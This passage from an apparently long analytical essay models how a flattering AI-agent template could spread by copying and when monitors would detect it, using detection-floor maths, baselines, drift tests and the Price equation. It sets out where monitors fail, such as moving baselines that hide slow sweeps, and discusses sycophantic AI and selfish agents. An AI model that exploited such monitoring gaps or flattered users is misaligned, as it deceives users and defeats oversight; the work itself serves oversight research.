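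Suppose the template's advantage falls in the same way, from 0.1 per week when it is rare to zero at 50%. The template reaches 10% in week 119, only two or three weeks later than with a constant advantage, but it doesn't reach 40% until week 156 and never quite reaches a majority. Now suppose the advantage instead rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3 by the time the template reaches 50%, perhaps because people like to use what their colleagues use. The template then reaches 10% in week 113 and a majority only 11 weeks later. It spends 91% of its rise to a majority below 10%, compared with 84% when the advantage is constant.

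In both cases the early part of the curve barely changes, because a rare variant hardly alters the population around it. The second premise can therefore still hold when the advantage varies smoothly with prevalence, as long as the variant has an advantage when it is rare.

Some variants have an advantage only once they are common. In the model in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), AI agents run farms, trade crops to make beer, and decide how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. "Norm enforcers" give some to humans and refuse to trade with agents that do not share their principles. Selfish agents keep all their beer, but while they are rare they find almost nobody to trade with. If norm enforcers give away half their beer, Chassang's equations imply that selfish agents lose ground when they make up less than a third of the population and gain ground when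 they make up more. Their advantage is about nine times as large at 50% of the population as at 35%. A selfish variant that started at one in a million would therefore disappear rather than spread slowly.

Chassang also ran the game with 100 farms controlled by a language model. The agents revised their written principles after every round, with a 25% chance that one principle would be rewritten from scratch. Norm enforcement delayed the decline. Humans received 27% of the beer over the whole run when the agents began as norm enforcers, compared with 14% when they began as simple altruists. But in the last 20 of the 100 rounds, humans received around 6% on average, whichever principles the agents had started with. Chassang notes that the norm enforcers' collapse was steeper once selfish agents were common enough. A threshold can stop a new variant while it is rare, but it may fail if the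 copying process keeps producing more of them.

Other work on language-model agents also finds that the outcome can depend on the starting mixture. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) modelled large populations whose agents interact in pairs and settle on one of two words. For some models and word pairs, agreement on either word was stable, so a few agents that preferred the other word could not overturn it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applied the replicator equation to three types of agent whose payoffs depended on the mixture. Each type began with a third of the population, so the results can show which types survive but not the long period in which a rare type becomes common.

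### Separate subpopulations

Agents copied within one company's library may rarely reach another's. Suppose ten libraries of equal size share the agent population and the flattering template begins in one of them. A starting share of one agent in a million overall is one in 100,000 within that library, so the template reaches half of the library in week 115. Overall prevalence is then 5%, compared with 9% in a well-mixed population. By week 161, prevalence is 91% in the well-mixed population but only 10% in the divided one, where it stays until somebody carries the template into another library.

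Even then, the variant may not spread. *Adaptation in structured populations and fuzzy boundaries between hard and soft sweeps* notes that a gene that is useful where it arose can be neutral or harmful in the subpopulations it moves to.

Even without sharp boundaries, a sweep can be slowed if individuals reproduce only locally. In some of their simulations, Chotai and colleagues placed individuals on a map and allowed them to leave offspring only nearby. The favoured mutation spread outwards, and the population could change only at the edge of the area it had reached. With an advantage of 0.01, the mutation took about 1.7 times as long to take over the whole population as it did in a well-mixed one. With an advantage of 0.1, it took about 2.1 times as long, or some 730 generations instead of 340.

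A variant that spreads as a ripple also spends a smaller share of its rise at low prevalence. Once the ripple is under way, its radius grows at a steady speed, so prevalence grows roughly with the square of time. Of the time it takes to reach a majority, the variant spends about 45% below 10% prevalence and only 14% below 1%, compared with 84% and 67% for the template in the worked example. If people copy agents mainly from those close to them, a variant could therefore take longer to become dominant and still spend less than half of its rise below 10%.

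## What a monitor can see while a variant is rare

The third premise is that monitors cannot tell a rare variant from the background. Whether this is true depends on what counts as noticing a variant. A monitor may detect a single carrier, but showing that carriers are becoming more common takes many more observations, and people can know about a rise for months before they recognise that it is important.

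OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless episode in which the company measured a change in a model's behaviour months before tracing its cause. In November 2025, a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in ChatGPT's answers asked for both words to be included in a check of the model's verbal tics. The check showed that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time, and traced the cause only some months later, after a newer model had mentioned the creatures even more often. The delay came from people's judgement, not from the statistics. The episode was not a selective sweep, because rewards in training had produced the habit.

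Suppose for now that the background is constant, meaning that a monitor would record the same average rate every week if the variant were absent.

### Seeing a carrier

The easiest variant to find is one with a marker, a recorded feature such as a lineage identifier by which a monitor can count carriers directly. If the monitor checks n random runs, its chance of finding at least one carrier is

1 − (1−p)^n.

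A monitor needs about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing a variant at least once when its prevalence is 1%, and about 3,000 when it is 0.1%. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* (Wohl, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same formula used to get these numbers.

A monitor that samples every week does better, because the earlier weeks count too. At prevalence p it expects np carriers in this week's sample. Last week it expected fewer by a factor of e^(−s), the week before fewer by the same factor again, and so on. For a small s, all these weeks together add up to about

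np/s

expected sightings. The chance that the monitor has still found nothing is e^(−np/s), which means that the prevalence at first sighting follows an exponential distribution with a mean of about s/n.

In the worked example, s/n is 0.1/10,000, or one agent in 100,000. The flattering template reaches that level in week 23, and the monitor has a 95% chance of seeing a carrier by week 34, when prevalence is three in 100,000. If s were 0.01, the monitor would first see a carrier, on average, when the template had only doubled from its starting share of one in a million.

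Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, extend this rule to detectors that miss some carriers and to traits that take time to show. With a hit rate h and a delay of λ weeks before a new carrier becomes detectable, the mean is

s e^(sλ)/(hn).

If the monitor misses one carrier in ten and each new copy needs four weeks with a user before it starts to flatter, the variant's average frequency at first sighting in the worked example rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 60,000. The delay matters less for slow variants. In Mastin and colleagues' case study of a slow-spreading disease of rhododendrons, a test gained only about 4% from being able to detect infection 11 days earlier than visual inspection. The test also cost more and missed more infections, so inspection was the better choice.

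All this assumes random sampling of agents, but the monitor in the worked example samples runs. If people use each flattering agent twice as much as an ordinary one, carriers' share of the sample is about twice their share of the population, and the monitor finds one sooner. If the people who most enjoy flattery tend to opt out of data collection, the monitor finds one later. More checks do not correct this bias, because the additional runs come from the same skewed pool.

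A monitor also can't reliably predict from a first sighting whether a variant will spread. In a population of a million agents, a frequency of one in 100,000 is ten agents. If each agent is replaced about once a week, the template's advantage is 0.1 per generation, and a single copy has a 9.5% chance of spreading rather than dying out, a figure Chotai and colleagues confirmed in their simulations. The chance that all ten copies die out is then about 37%.

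Templates that survive from a single copy tend to have spread unusually fast at first, by chance. *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics* (Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues, 2021) shows that surviving lineages are on average larger than the smooth curve predicts, by a factor of one over the chance of survival. If that chance is 9.5%, the factor is about ten, and the template would reach every later stage of its rise about 23 weeks earlier. The logistic curve therefore overstates how long a successful variant stays rare if it began as a single agent.

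### False alarms

Without a marker, a monitor has to judge flattery from what the agent writes. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the runs by flattering agents (its hit rate, h) and 0.5% of the runs by ordinary agents (its false-alarm rate, a). The 0.5% includes genuine flattery by ordinary agents as well as plain mistakes. The share of all runs that the classifier flags is

a + Dp, where D = h − a.

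At a prevalence of 0.1%, a weekly sample of 10,000 runs produces about 50 flags from ordinary agents and 9 from flattering ones. About 15% of the flags are correct, so a reviewer who opened a few of them might reasonably conclude that the classifier doesn't work.

The number of flags also carries information. With no flattering agents present, the weekly count averages 50 and typically varies by about 7 in either direction. A "three-sigma" alarm, set at three times that variation above the average, requires about 71 flags. The template reaches that count in week 78, when the prevalence of flattering agents is 0.24%. Seven in ten of the flags are still false at that point, but the count is good evidence that something has changed, because chance alone would trigger the alarm only about once in 14 years of weekly checks.

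Reviewers can also follow up the flags by reading the system prompts. Reading 59 a week is not much work, and a reviewer who noticed that nine of them contained the same instructions to flatter would have found a marker. The monitor could then count carriers directly. This is harder if the trait is in the weights, because there is no instruction to read.

### Averages

Some monitors score every run for some value, such as honesty towards the user, and watch the average instead of classifying individual runs. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, so the weekly average of 10,000 runs has a noise σ of 0.01. Suppose also that flattering agents score 0.2 lower than the rest, so the average falls by 0.2p when their prevalence is p. A three-sigma alarm goes off when the average has fallen by 0.03, which happens at a prevalence of 15%. The template doesn't reach that prevalence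 until week 121.

The premise is close to the truth for monitors like this one. Two incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show the difficulty, although both involved faults rather than variants that spread by copying. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on August 5, 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. On August 29 a routine change made the error much more common, and at the worst hour on August 31 it affected 16% of requests. Users had been complaining since early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so D was small.

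On the scale of the example, a fault in 0.8% of runs would lower the average score by about a sixth of its weekly noise, and a fault in 16% would only just trigger an alarm. But the faulty requests could have been counted directly from the start if anybody had known what to look for. Once Anthropic knew, it could measure the error on another company's platform at less than 0.0004% of requests.

The second incident came in spring 2026, when three changes made Anthropic's coding agent worse for different groups of users at different times. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the early complaints again looked like normal variation, and the company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. One of the changes, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers then ran a broader set of evaluations,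 removing lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place. Testing the prompt with and without the instruction revealed an effect that ordinary testing had missed, which supports checking templates one by one before people can copy them.

### How evidence adds up

The alarms in the flattery and honesty examples use one week at a time, which ignores most of the evidence. A spreading variant raises every week's reading slightly, and by a little more each week. A monitor can add these small excesses together.

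The best way to do so is to weight each week by the size of the excess expected in it, so that recent weeks count most. Suppose the weekly noise is independent, with standard deviation σ. The weighted total then stands out from the noise by a factor of D/σ times the square root of the sum of p² over all weeks so far. While the variant is rare, p shrinks by a factor of e^(−s) with each step back in time, so p² shrinks by e^(−2s) and the sum comes to about p²/(2s). If an alarm requires k standard deviations, the detection floor is

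p = (kσ/D) √(2s).

For the flattery classifier, σ = √(a(1−a)/n) ≈ 0.0007. The table gives the floors for k = 3.

| Method | s = 0.1 per week | s = 0.01 per week | s = 0.001 per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery classifier, one week at a time | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Flattery classifier, all weeks combined | 0.11% | 0.033% | 0.011% |
| Average score, one week at a time | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Average score, all weeks combined | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.67% |

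A monitor that combines its readings over time detects a slow sweep at a lower prevalence than a fast one, because a slow variant stays longer at each level and the monitor gets more readings before the level changes. This contradicts the late-detection argument that a small advantage (s) helps a variant go unnoticed. The combined readings provide about as much evidence as 1/(2s) weeks of readings at the current prevalence, which is 5 weeks for s = 0.1 and 500 weeks for s = 0.001.

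In the worked example, combining the weeks brings the alarm forward modestly, from week 78 to week 70. These are typical dates, and chance delays the alarm a little about half the time.

Better classifiers and larger samples also help, but with diminishing returns. Checking ten times as many runs cuts the average frequency at which a marked carrier is first seen tenfold, but it cuts the lowest frequency the classifier can detect only by a factor of about three, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% lowers the classifier's limit by roughly the same factor.

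A monitor can detect a rarer variant if it samples where that variant is concentrated. When OpenAI investigated ChatGPT's goblin mentions, it found that the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore about 27 times as common there as in ChatGPT overall. If flattering templates were equally concentrated in one slice of responses, and the monitor ran all its checks on that slice, its detection floor would correspond to an overall prevalence of about 0.004% instead of 0.11%. Somebody would first have to guess which slice to watch. Planners of disease surveillance commonly overlook such differences between groups, according to *A method of determining where to target surveillance efforts* (2017).

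### What the low floors assume

The formula treats the background rate as known, but a real monitor has to estimate it, and needs records much longer than 1/s to separate a steady background from a slow rise. This is easy enough for s = 0.1. If the monitor has been running since the template appeared, estimating the background from the same data raises the floor from 0.11% to about 0.125%. For s = 0.001, 1/s is 1,000 weeks, or 19 years. Nobody has records of AI agents that go back that far, so the lowest floors in the table are the least realistic.

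The noise must also be independent from week to week. Background wander, which is slow background change unrelated to the variant, violates this assumption and most harms monitors that combine many weeks.

The monitor must also measure the right trait. None of OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update measured flattery, so running them for longer would not have revealed it.

The example also assumes that the classifier flags 90% of a flattering agent's runs (D = 0.9). A template that flatters people only slightly might do so visibly in just one run in ten, which would lower D to about 0.09. The floor would then rise from 0.11% to 1.1%, which the template would reach in week 93.

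A weak advantage and a weak trait may go together. If a template's copying advantage is proportional to how much it flatters people, a template with a tenth of the advantage also has a tenth of the visible effect, so D falls along with s. The floor then rises from 0.11% at s = 0.1 to 0.33% at s = 0.01 and 1.1% at s = 0.001, which makes slower sweeps harder to catch. Slower sweeps are easier to catch only when the small advantage comes from something other than a small trait, for example when a strongly flattering template spreads slowly because few people browse the library.

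Since nobody has measured s for a value among deployed agents, it is unclear which case is more common.

### What current instruments record

Companies already classify AI behaviour in real traffic, and sometimes measure very low rates. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for more than factual answers. A Claude model then identified 3,307 values expressed in the AI's replies, three quarters of which each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations. Undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality" mostly appeared in about 0.01%, or some 30 conversations each.

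The template in the worked example reaches 0.01% in week 46. But Huang and colleagues counted conversations in which a value appeared, and the same model may express "amorality" to one user and not to the next. They suspected that users had tricked the model in some of these cases, and passed possible examples to Anthropic's safety teams. To protect privacy, they also removed any feature that appeared in only one or a few conversations, a rule that would delete the first sighting of a new variant.

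Watching thousands of values at once creates more false alarms. With a three-sigma threshold, 3,307 steady values would produce four or five a week by chance. Huang and colleagues required 4.33 standard deviations when they tested which values went with which tasks, to correct for the number of comparisons. Using that threshold for k in the flattery monitor would raise its detection floor only from 0.11% to 0.15%, so looking for thousands of possible changes is statistically not much harder than looking for one. People still have to decide which changes deserve attention.

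*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for something closer to the harms of flattery. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, keeping almost 90% of the relevant ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The stronger model rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. The lowest rate reported with a confidence interval was 0.018% (95% CI 0.016% to 0.021%), for conversations in which users had apparently acted against their own values, often by sending a message that the AI had drafted and then regretting it.

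That interval accounts for sampling error but not for classifier errors. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale this counts "moderate" rated as "severe" as agreement. Some classifier errors are visible in the results. Among conversations flagged because users seemed to treat the AI as an authority, the second most common kind instead had users demanding that the AI call them "Master".

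Still, the false-alarm rate for severe reality distortion can't be much above 0.076%, since that figure includes false alarms. This is far below the 0.5% in the flattery example. If Anthropic repeated the analysis every week on 1.5 million conversations, and a variant caused severe distortion in one in a hundred of its conversations, a three-sigma alarm would come when the variant's prevalence reached roughly 0.8%. That would be early in a sweep, even though so few of the carriers' conversations would show the trait.

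Monitoring of coding agents has found even lower rates. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months and had received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest level. That is at most one alert in 10,000 runs, and many came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. The monitor also caught every case that employees had reported separately, but this is a weak test of its hit rate because employees can report only what they notice.

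Except for the open-ended list of values, these instruments look for kinds of behaviour that somebody has already defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to find problems that nobody has named. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, then assess whether the model did something wrong. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. That is useful but modest, since a problem that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would still appear in only about two in a thousand of those selected.

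More capable judges found more real problems with fewer false alarms. However, Sheahan measured this on a test set in which problems were more common than in real traffic, which makes any classifier's flags look more reliable. If half the runs in a test set came from flattering agents, over 99% of the example classifier's flags would be correct, compared with 15% if only 0.1% of runs did.

Starting with unhappy users is also a poor way to find flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more approval than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

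## Telling a slow sweep from ordinary change

The lowest detection floors so far depend on a constant background, which lets a monitor add up small excesses for years. But ordinary agents and their users change, so a gradual rise in flattery may have nothing to do with any variant. The third premise is strongest here.

### What moves the background

The share of runs that the classifier flags could rise when new customers bring different tasks. For example, people who want comments on their poems probably get more praise than people who want help with a spreadsheet. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a tool that looks for changes in an agent's persona by comparing prompts with a set of example texts. A fixed set gradually stops matching what real users write, so the tool lets users mark false alerts and then retrains on that feedback.

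Developers also update models. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can change while its public name stays the same. For instance, the model might become warmer and more sycophantic. An update like that would raise the flagged share for every template that runs on the model, regardless of which templates people copy.

The classifier that grades the runs can change too. It may be a language model, and a newer version will flag different runs. Climate researchers have the same problem with thermometers and satellites. Climate Data Guide's *Trend Analysis* warns that a new instrument or a different mix of observations can produce a trend that looks significant but isn't real.

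Finally, agents with memory learn, often in ways their users want. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents negotiated with one another over repeated rounds. Their behaviour drifted visibly, but most measures of their wording stayed flat. The exception was the share of new vocabulary, which fell from about 50% to about 12%. The amount of background change a monitor detects therefore depends partly on what it measures.

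An analyst can correct for a sudden change with a known date, such as a new classifier. Many small changes with no clear date are harder to correct for. Together they make up the background wander, and τ is its typical size per week.

### Why slower variants become harder to find

Suppose the background follows a random walk, moving up or down by a random amount each week from where it was the week before. If a typical weekly move is τ, the typical move over t weeks is τ√t. With τ = 0.001 (0.1 percentage points), the flagged share typically moves by about 0.7 percentage points in a year.

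The monitor can no longer compare its readings with a known level. It can only use the changes from one week to the next. A rare variant adds about Dsp to each week's change, where D is the difference between the classifier's hit rate and its false-alarm rate. The background adds a random amount of about τ. If the monitor gives more weight to the weeks in which it expects a larger change, the sum of p² over all weeks again comes to about p²/(2s), and the total stands out from the wander by a factor of (Dp/τ)√(s/2). An alarm at k standard deviations then requires a prevalence of about

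p = (kτ/D) √(2/s).

With a steady background, the floor was (kσ/D)√(2s), which falls as s gets smaller. With a moving background, it rises as s gets smaller, because a slower variant adds less to each week's change while the background moves just as much. The table compares the two floors for the flattery classifier, with D = 0.895, k = 3 and τ = 0.001. "Rise left" is the share of the variant's rise time, from one in a million to 50%, that remains when it reaches the floor.

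| s per week | Floor, steady background | Rise left | Floor, wandering background | Rise left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 49% | 1.5% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 0.033% | 58% | 4.7% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 0.011% | 66% | 15% | 13% |

In the worked example, the wander delays the alarm from week 70 to about week 96. Checking a million runs a week instead of 10,000 would barely help, because it would make the readings more precise without reducing the wander, which is a real change in the background.

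When a monitor has both sampling noise and wander, the two floors roughly add up. Their sum is smallest near s = τ/σ, where the two effects balance. For the flattery classifier that is about 1.4 per week, and below that rate, the slower a variant spreads, the harder it is to find. The monitor that averages honesty scores has much noisier readings (σ = 0.01), so if its background also wanders by 0.001 a week, the balance point is s = 0.1 per week.

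The formula is only approximate above a prevalence of about 10%, where the variant's growth is already slowing. For s = 0.001, a fuller calculation gives nearly 16% instead of 15%.

These results depend heavily on τ, and there seems to be no published measurement of it for a monitor of deployed agents. A weekly wander of 0.1 points is large for a background of 0.5%. With a tenth of that wander, the floor for s = 0.1 would be about 0.25%, including sampling noise. But a less stable background might wander by a full point a week. The template in the worked example would then reach about 16% before the alarm, and a template with s below about 0.013 would reach a majority before triggering it.

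The random walk is also a pessimistic assumption, because it lets the background drift without limit. Many backgrounds probably move back towards a usual level, for example when seasonal users leave. Suppose half of any deviation disappears within a year, and a long record has established the usual level. Leaving out sampling noise, the floors for the three values of s become about 1.3%, 2.0% and 1.0%. The hardest variant to detect is then one that grows about as fast as the background recovers, and slower variants are easier to detect. Slower sweeps are therefore always harder to detect only if the background never returns to a usual level, or if the record is too short to show that it does.

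Wander does not affect a monitor that counts carriers by a marker, and comparison with an unchanging reference model can remove part of it.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Many monitors compare each reading with a baseline, which is an average of earlier readings. A fixed baseline averages readings from one early period, while a moving baseline averages those from the last w weeks.

A fixed baseline preserves the evidence of a slow sweep, but it also lets every other slow change accumulate. For the flattery classifier, a three-sigma alarm goes off when the flagged share is about 0.21 points above the baseline. With τ = 0.001, wander alone typically moves the share that far in four or five weeks. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, or would reset the baseline.

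A moving baseline resets itself continuously, which prevents most of these false alarms but also hides slow sweeps. A variant gains share fastest at a prevalence of 50%, when it gains s/4 per week. The average of the last w weeks describes the situation about w/2 weeks ago. On the average path of a sweep, the reading therefore never departs from the baseline by more than about

sDw/8.

The honesty monitor, for example, has D = 0.2, σ = 0.01 and a baseline of 26 weeks. Its three-sigma alarm requires a departure of 0.03, and a sweep can cause a departure of at most 0.65s. A variant with s below about 0.046 per week can therefore spread from one agent in a million to the entire population without triggering the alarm by itself.

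A sweep at s = 0.01 could still trigger the alarm by chance. It shifts the readings by at most two thirds of their weekly noise, which raises the probability of an alarm in any one week from about 0.1% to just under 1%. A few extra alarms might go off over several years, and each would look like a false alarm. The variant in the worked example spreads fast enough to trigger the alarm, but only in week 127, when a quarter of all agents carry it. With a known, steady background, the same monitor would have raised the alarm in week 121.

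Lengthening the window from six months to two years helps somewhat, because the honesty monitor could then detect variants down to about s = 0.012. But a wandering background typically differs from its own average by τ√(w/3), so making the window four times as long doubles that difference.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same trade-off in simulated groups of agents. Fixed baselines flag legitimate learning, while moving baselines adjust to slow change instead of flagging it. They conjecture that every monitor has this trade-off.

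### How long a trend takes to show

Environmental scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, because ozone and temperature records also contain slow trends hidden in noise that carries over from one month to the next. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for how many years of monthly data a researcher needs:

n* = [ (3.3 σ_N / |ω₀|) · √((1+φ)/(1−φ)) ]^(2/3).

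Here ω₀ is the trend per year, σ_N is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, and φ is the correlation between one month's noise and the next. After n* years, the researcher has a 90% chance of detecting the trend at the 95% confidence level. If the noise is 10% and the trend is 5% per decade, detection takes 16.3 years when φ = 0 and 23.4 years when φ = 0.5. A sudden shift in the record, such as one caused by a new instrument, can add 50% or more to the detection time.

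The same formula works for weekly data and a weekly trend if 11.4 replaces 3.3. A flattering template with s = 0.01 that has reached a prevalence of about 1.1% raises the flagged share by about 0.01 points a week, nearly in a straight line for the first few months. If the only noise is the flattery classifier's sampling noise, the monitor needs about 19 weeks of data to detect this trend. If the noise is the same size but has a week-to-week correlation of 0.5, the monitor needs 27 weeks, and at a correlation of 0.9 it needs about 50.

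The required time grows without limit as φ approaches 1, and the formula does not cover a random walk, where φ = 1. The formula also assumes a steady trend, but a sweep accelerates, so the formula is unreliable for periods much longer than 1/s.

A monitor's operators would have to estimate φ from their own records, and short records give poor estimates. For an ozone record from Tateno in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that a trend of 0.3% a year would take 13.6 years to detect. With only two years of data for estimating φ, the plausible range for that detection time would be 9 to 20 years. Operators who ignore the correlation will find trends that are not there. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Naturally Trendy*, argue more broadly that the statistical significance of a trend depends on subjective assumptions about the process behind the noise.

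A slow sweep can also be mistaken for ordinary change. One well-known surface temperature record shows clear long-term warming, but Climate Data Guide notes that it includes 10- to 15-year stretches of falling temperatures. Similarly, a few months of declining flattery would not rule out a slow sweep.

### Selection or chance

Even an exact count of carriers does not show why their share is rising, because copying involves luck. A template may spread because a popular blogger happened to pick it, and the next blogger may pick a different one. Biologists call such random change genetic drift, and they test for it before concluding that a variant has an advantage.

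One such test comes from Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*. Let ν be a variant's measured frequency. Chance moves frequencies more when ν is near 50% and when more time passes between measurements, so the test divides each change in ν by

√(2ν(1−ν)Δt),

where ν is the earlier frequency and Δt is the time between the two measurements. If only chance is at work, these rescaled changes average zero. A standard t-test then shows whether the actual average is too far from zero for chance to be a good explanation. The calculation needs at least three measurements, because two give a single change and no idea of how much such changes vary.

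Detecting weak selection requires a long record. For a variant that starts at 50%, Feder and colleagues calculate that 100 generations of data are best suited to detecting a selection coefficient of about 0.029 per generation, and 1,000 generations to detecting 0.0029. Small samples reduce the test's power further. In data from a virus experiment with samples of ten or fewer, only one mutation gave a significant result, although most of the mutations the researchers had identified were probably beneficial. The test also works poorly when a variant's frequency is close to zero, which is when it would be most useful for early warning.

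The effect of chance depends on the effective population size, roughly the number of independent copying decisions in each generation. Suppose the flattering template is at 1% and users replace their agents weekly. Selection with s = 0.1 adds about 0.1 points in the next week. If a million people choose independently, chance typically moves the share by 0.01 points, so anyone with exact counts can easily see the rise. But if most people use whatever a thousand popular accounts recommend, chance typically moves the share by 0.3 points. The rise would then take about 16 weeks to exceed three times what chance alone would typically produce in that time.

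*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) applies the same theory of chance to text that language models write and later learn from. When each round of learning uses a finite sample, the vocabulary shrinks even if nothing favours the surviving words.

The history of English shows how hard the distinction is in practice. Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, applied Feder and colleagues' test to 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", in a collection of more than 400 million words of American English from 1810 to 2009. They found selection in six verbs, with a false-discovery rate of 30%, so about two of the six are probably false positives. For most of the verbs, chance was enough to explain the change.

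They also showed that an S-shaped curve is weak evidence of selection. When they simulated pure chance and averaged the results over long periods, as linguists usually do with historical texts, the random path became a smooth S. Charting a template's share by month could produce the same misleading curve.

*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of dividing the two centuries into periods. Under most divisions, three to seven verbs appeared to be under selection, in line with the original result, but not always the same ones. "Light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" showed selection under most divisions. Around ten verbs never came close to showing it, and the result for the others depended on the division.

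Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) used a more reliable method in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change* and identified ten verbs as the most likely cases of selection. Only three of the six verbs that Newberry and colleagues had identified were among them. The ten also included "burn" and "spill", which Newberry and colleagues had attributed to chance.

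Researchers with 200 years of data can estimate how common selection is among a group of variants much better than they can identify which variants it favours. A similar estimate might be enough for a monitor of AI agents to show that something is selecting for flattery, but not to decide which template to withdraw.

A significant result also doesn't show what caused the change. Guerrero Montero and colleagues explain that their s includes everything that pushes a variant consistently in one direction. If a library steadily gains users who like flattery, the flattering template's share rises just as it would if existing users were switching to it.

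Chance and selection can also act one after the other. Newberry and colleagues suggest that "do" first became common in English questions ("Do you say?") largely by chance, and that this familiarity then gave it an advantage in negative statements ("You do not say"). A variant of an AI agent that has an advantage only once it is common could also spread largely by chance at first.

### Change without a sweep

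Flattery could also become more common without any template becoming dominant. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, shows how. For a library of templates, let q_i be the share of agents that use template i and z_i the rate at which those agents flatter. Let q_i′ be the share of next week's agents that descend from template i, and Δz_i the difference between their flattery rate and their parents'. The change in the average flattery rate is then

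Δz̄ = Σ (Δq_i) z_i + Σ q_i′ (Δz_i).

The first term is selection, the effect of templates gaining or losing share. It equals the covariance between a template's flattery and its relative success at being copied. The second term, which biologists call transmission, covers changes between parents and their descendants, such as edits to a template or an update to the model it runs on.

Some critics dismiss the equation as a tautology. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) agrees that it only rewrites the total change, but argues that separating the two parts is useful. The equation cannot forecast a sweep by itself, because it does not specify how the shares or the flattery rates will change after the first step.

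Suppose the library holds 1,000 templates, each with an equal share of agents. The agents flatter in 2% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between templates. Suppose also that a template's weekly growth rate is 0.02 higher for each standard deviation of extra flattery. The selection term is then 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01 points a week. After a year, average flattery has risen from 2% to about 2.5%. The share of agents using a template one standard deviation above the original average has risen from 0.1% to about 0.17%, and even the most flattering template probably has less than 2%.

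A monitor that counts carriers of each template would find no sweep, but one that tracks average flattery across 10,000 runs a week could detect the trend in about 30 weeks, though only if the background were steady.

Biologists have studied when a population changes in this diffuse way. Höllinger, Pennings and Hermisson (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation*, simulated 10,000 individuals facing a new threat, such as a pathogen. A mutation in any one of many genes was enough to make its carrier resistant. When suitable mutations at alternative genes arose less than about once every 20 generations, resistance spread through a sweep at a single gene. When more than about 50 arose per generation, it spread through small shifts at many genes. At rates in between, it spread through partial sweeps at several genes.

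Flattery is more like the case with many mutations, since anyone who writes a template can add a flattering instruction in their own words. The average level of flattery changes faster when the templates differ more. For traits influenced by many genes of small effect, *Rapid Evolutionary Adaptation in Response to Selection on Quantitative Traits* finds that the average approaches its new optimum at a rate proportional to the genetic variance, while individual gene frequencies change only slightly or moderately.

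The equation also explains why progress on one measure can hide what happens to another. In the simplest version of Eicher's simulation, the models' final test scores averaged about 0.4, however closely the test results matched true value. The average true value of their beliefs ended at −0.03 when test results were unrelated to true value and at 0.40 when the two matched perfectly. Anyone watching only the scores would have seen much the same improvement in both cases.

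In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) applied the Price equation to the training of a single language model. The population is the set of answers the model might give, and training makes some of them more probable. They gave a small model multiple-choice arithmetic questions along with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. The suggestion was usually right in some runs and usually wrong in others. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The covariance between sycophancy and the change in each answer's probability closely tracked this rise in sycophancy.

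Inside the training run, that rise in flattery came from selection among answers. Among agents that run on the model, it would count as transmission, because every template's next copies would flatter more even if no template gained share. A monitor that tracks average flattery would record the same rise from selection or transmission, so it would also need lineage records to tell them apart.

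## How much time is left after the alarm

Suppose a monitor copes with all of this and raises the alarm when the flattering template is at 10%. If the template started at one agent in a million, 84% of the time it takes to reach a majority has already passed. When the rise is very slow, the remaining 16% can still last many weeks, and responders need weeks to act. Premise 4 holds that this lead time is shorter than the response time, R, so testing it requires measuring both in calendar time.

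### Share of the rise and calendar time

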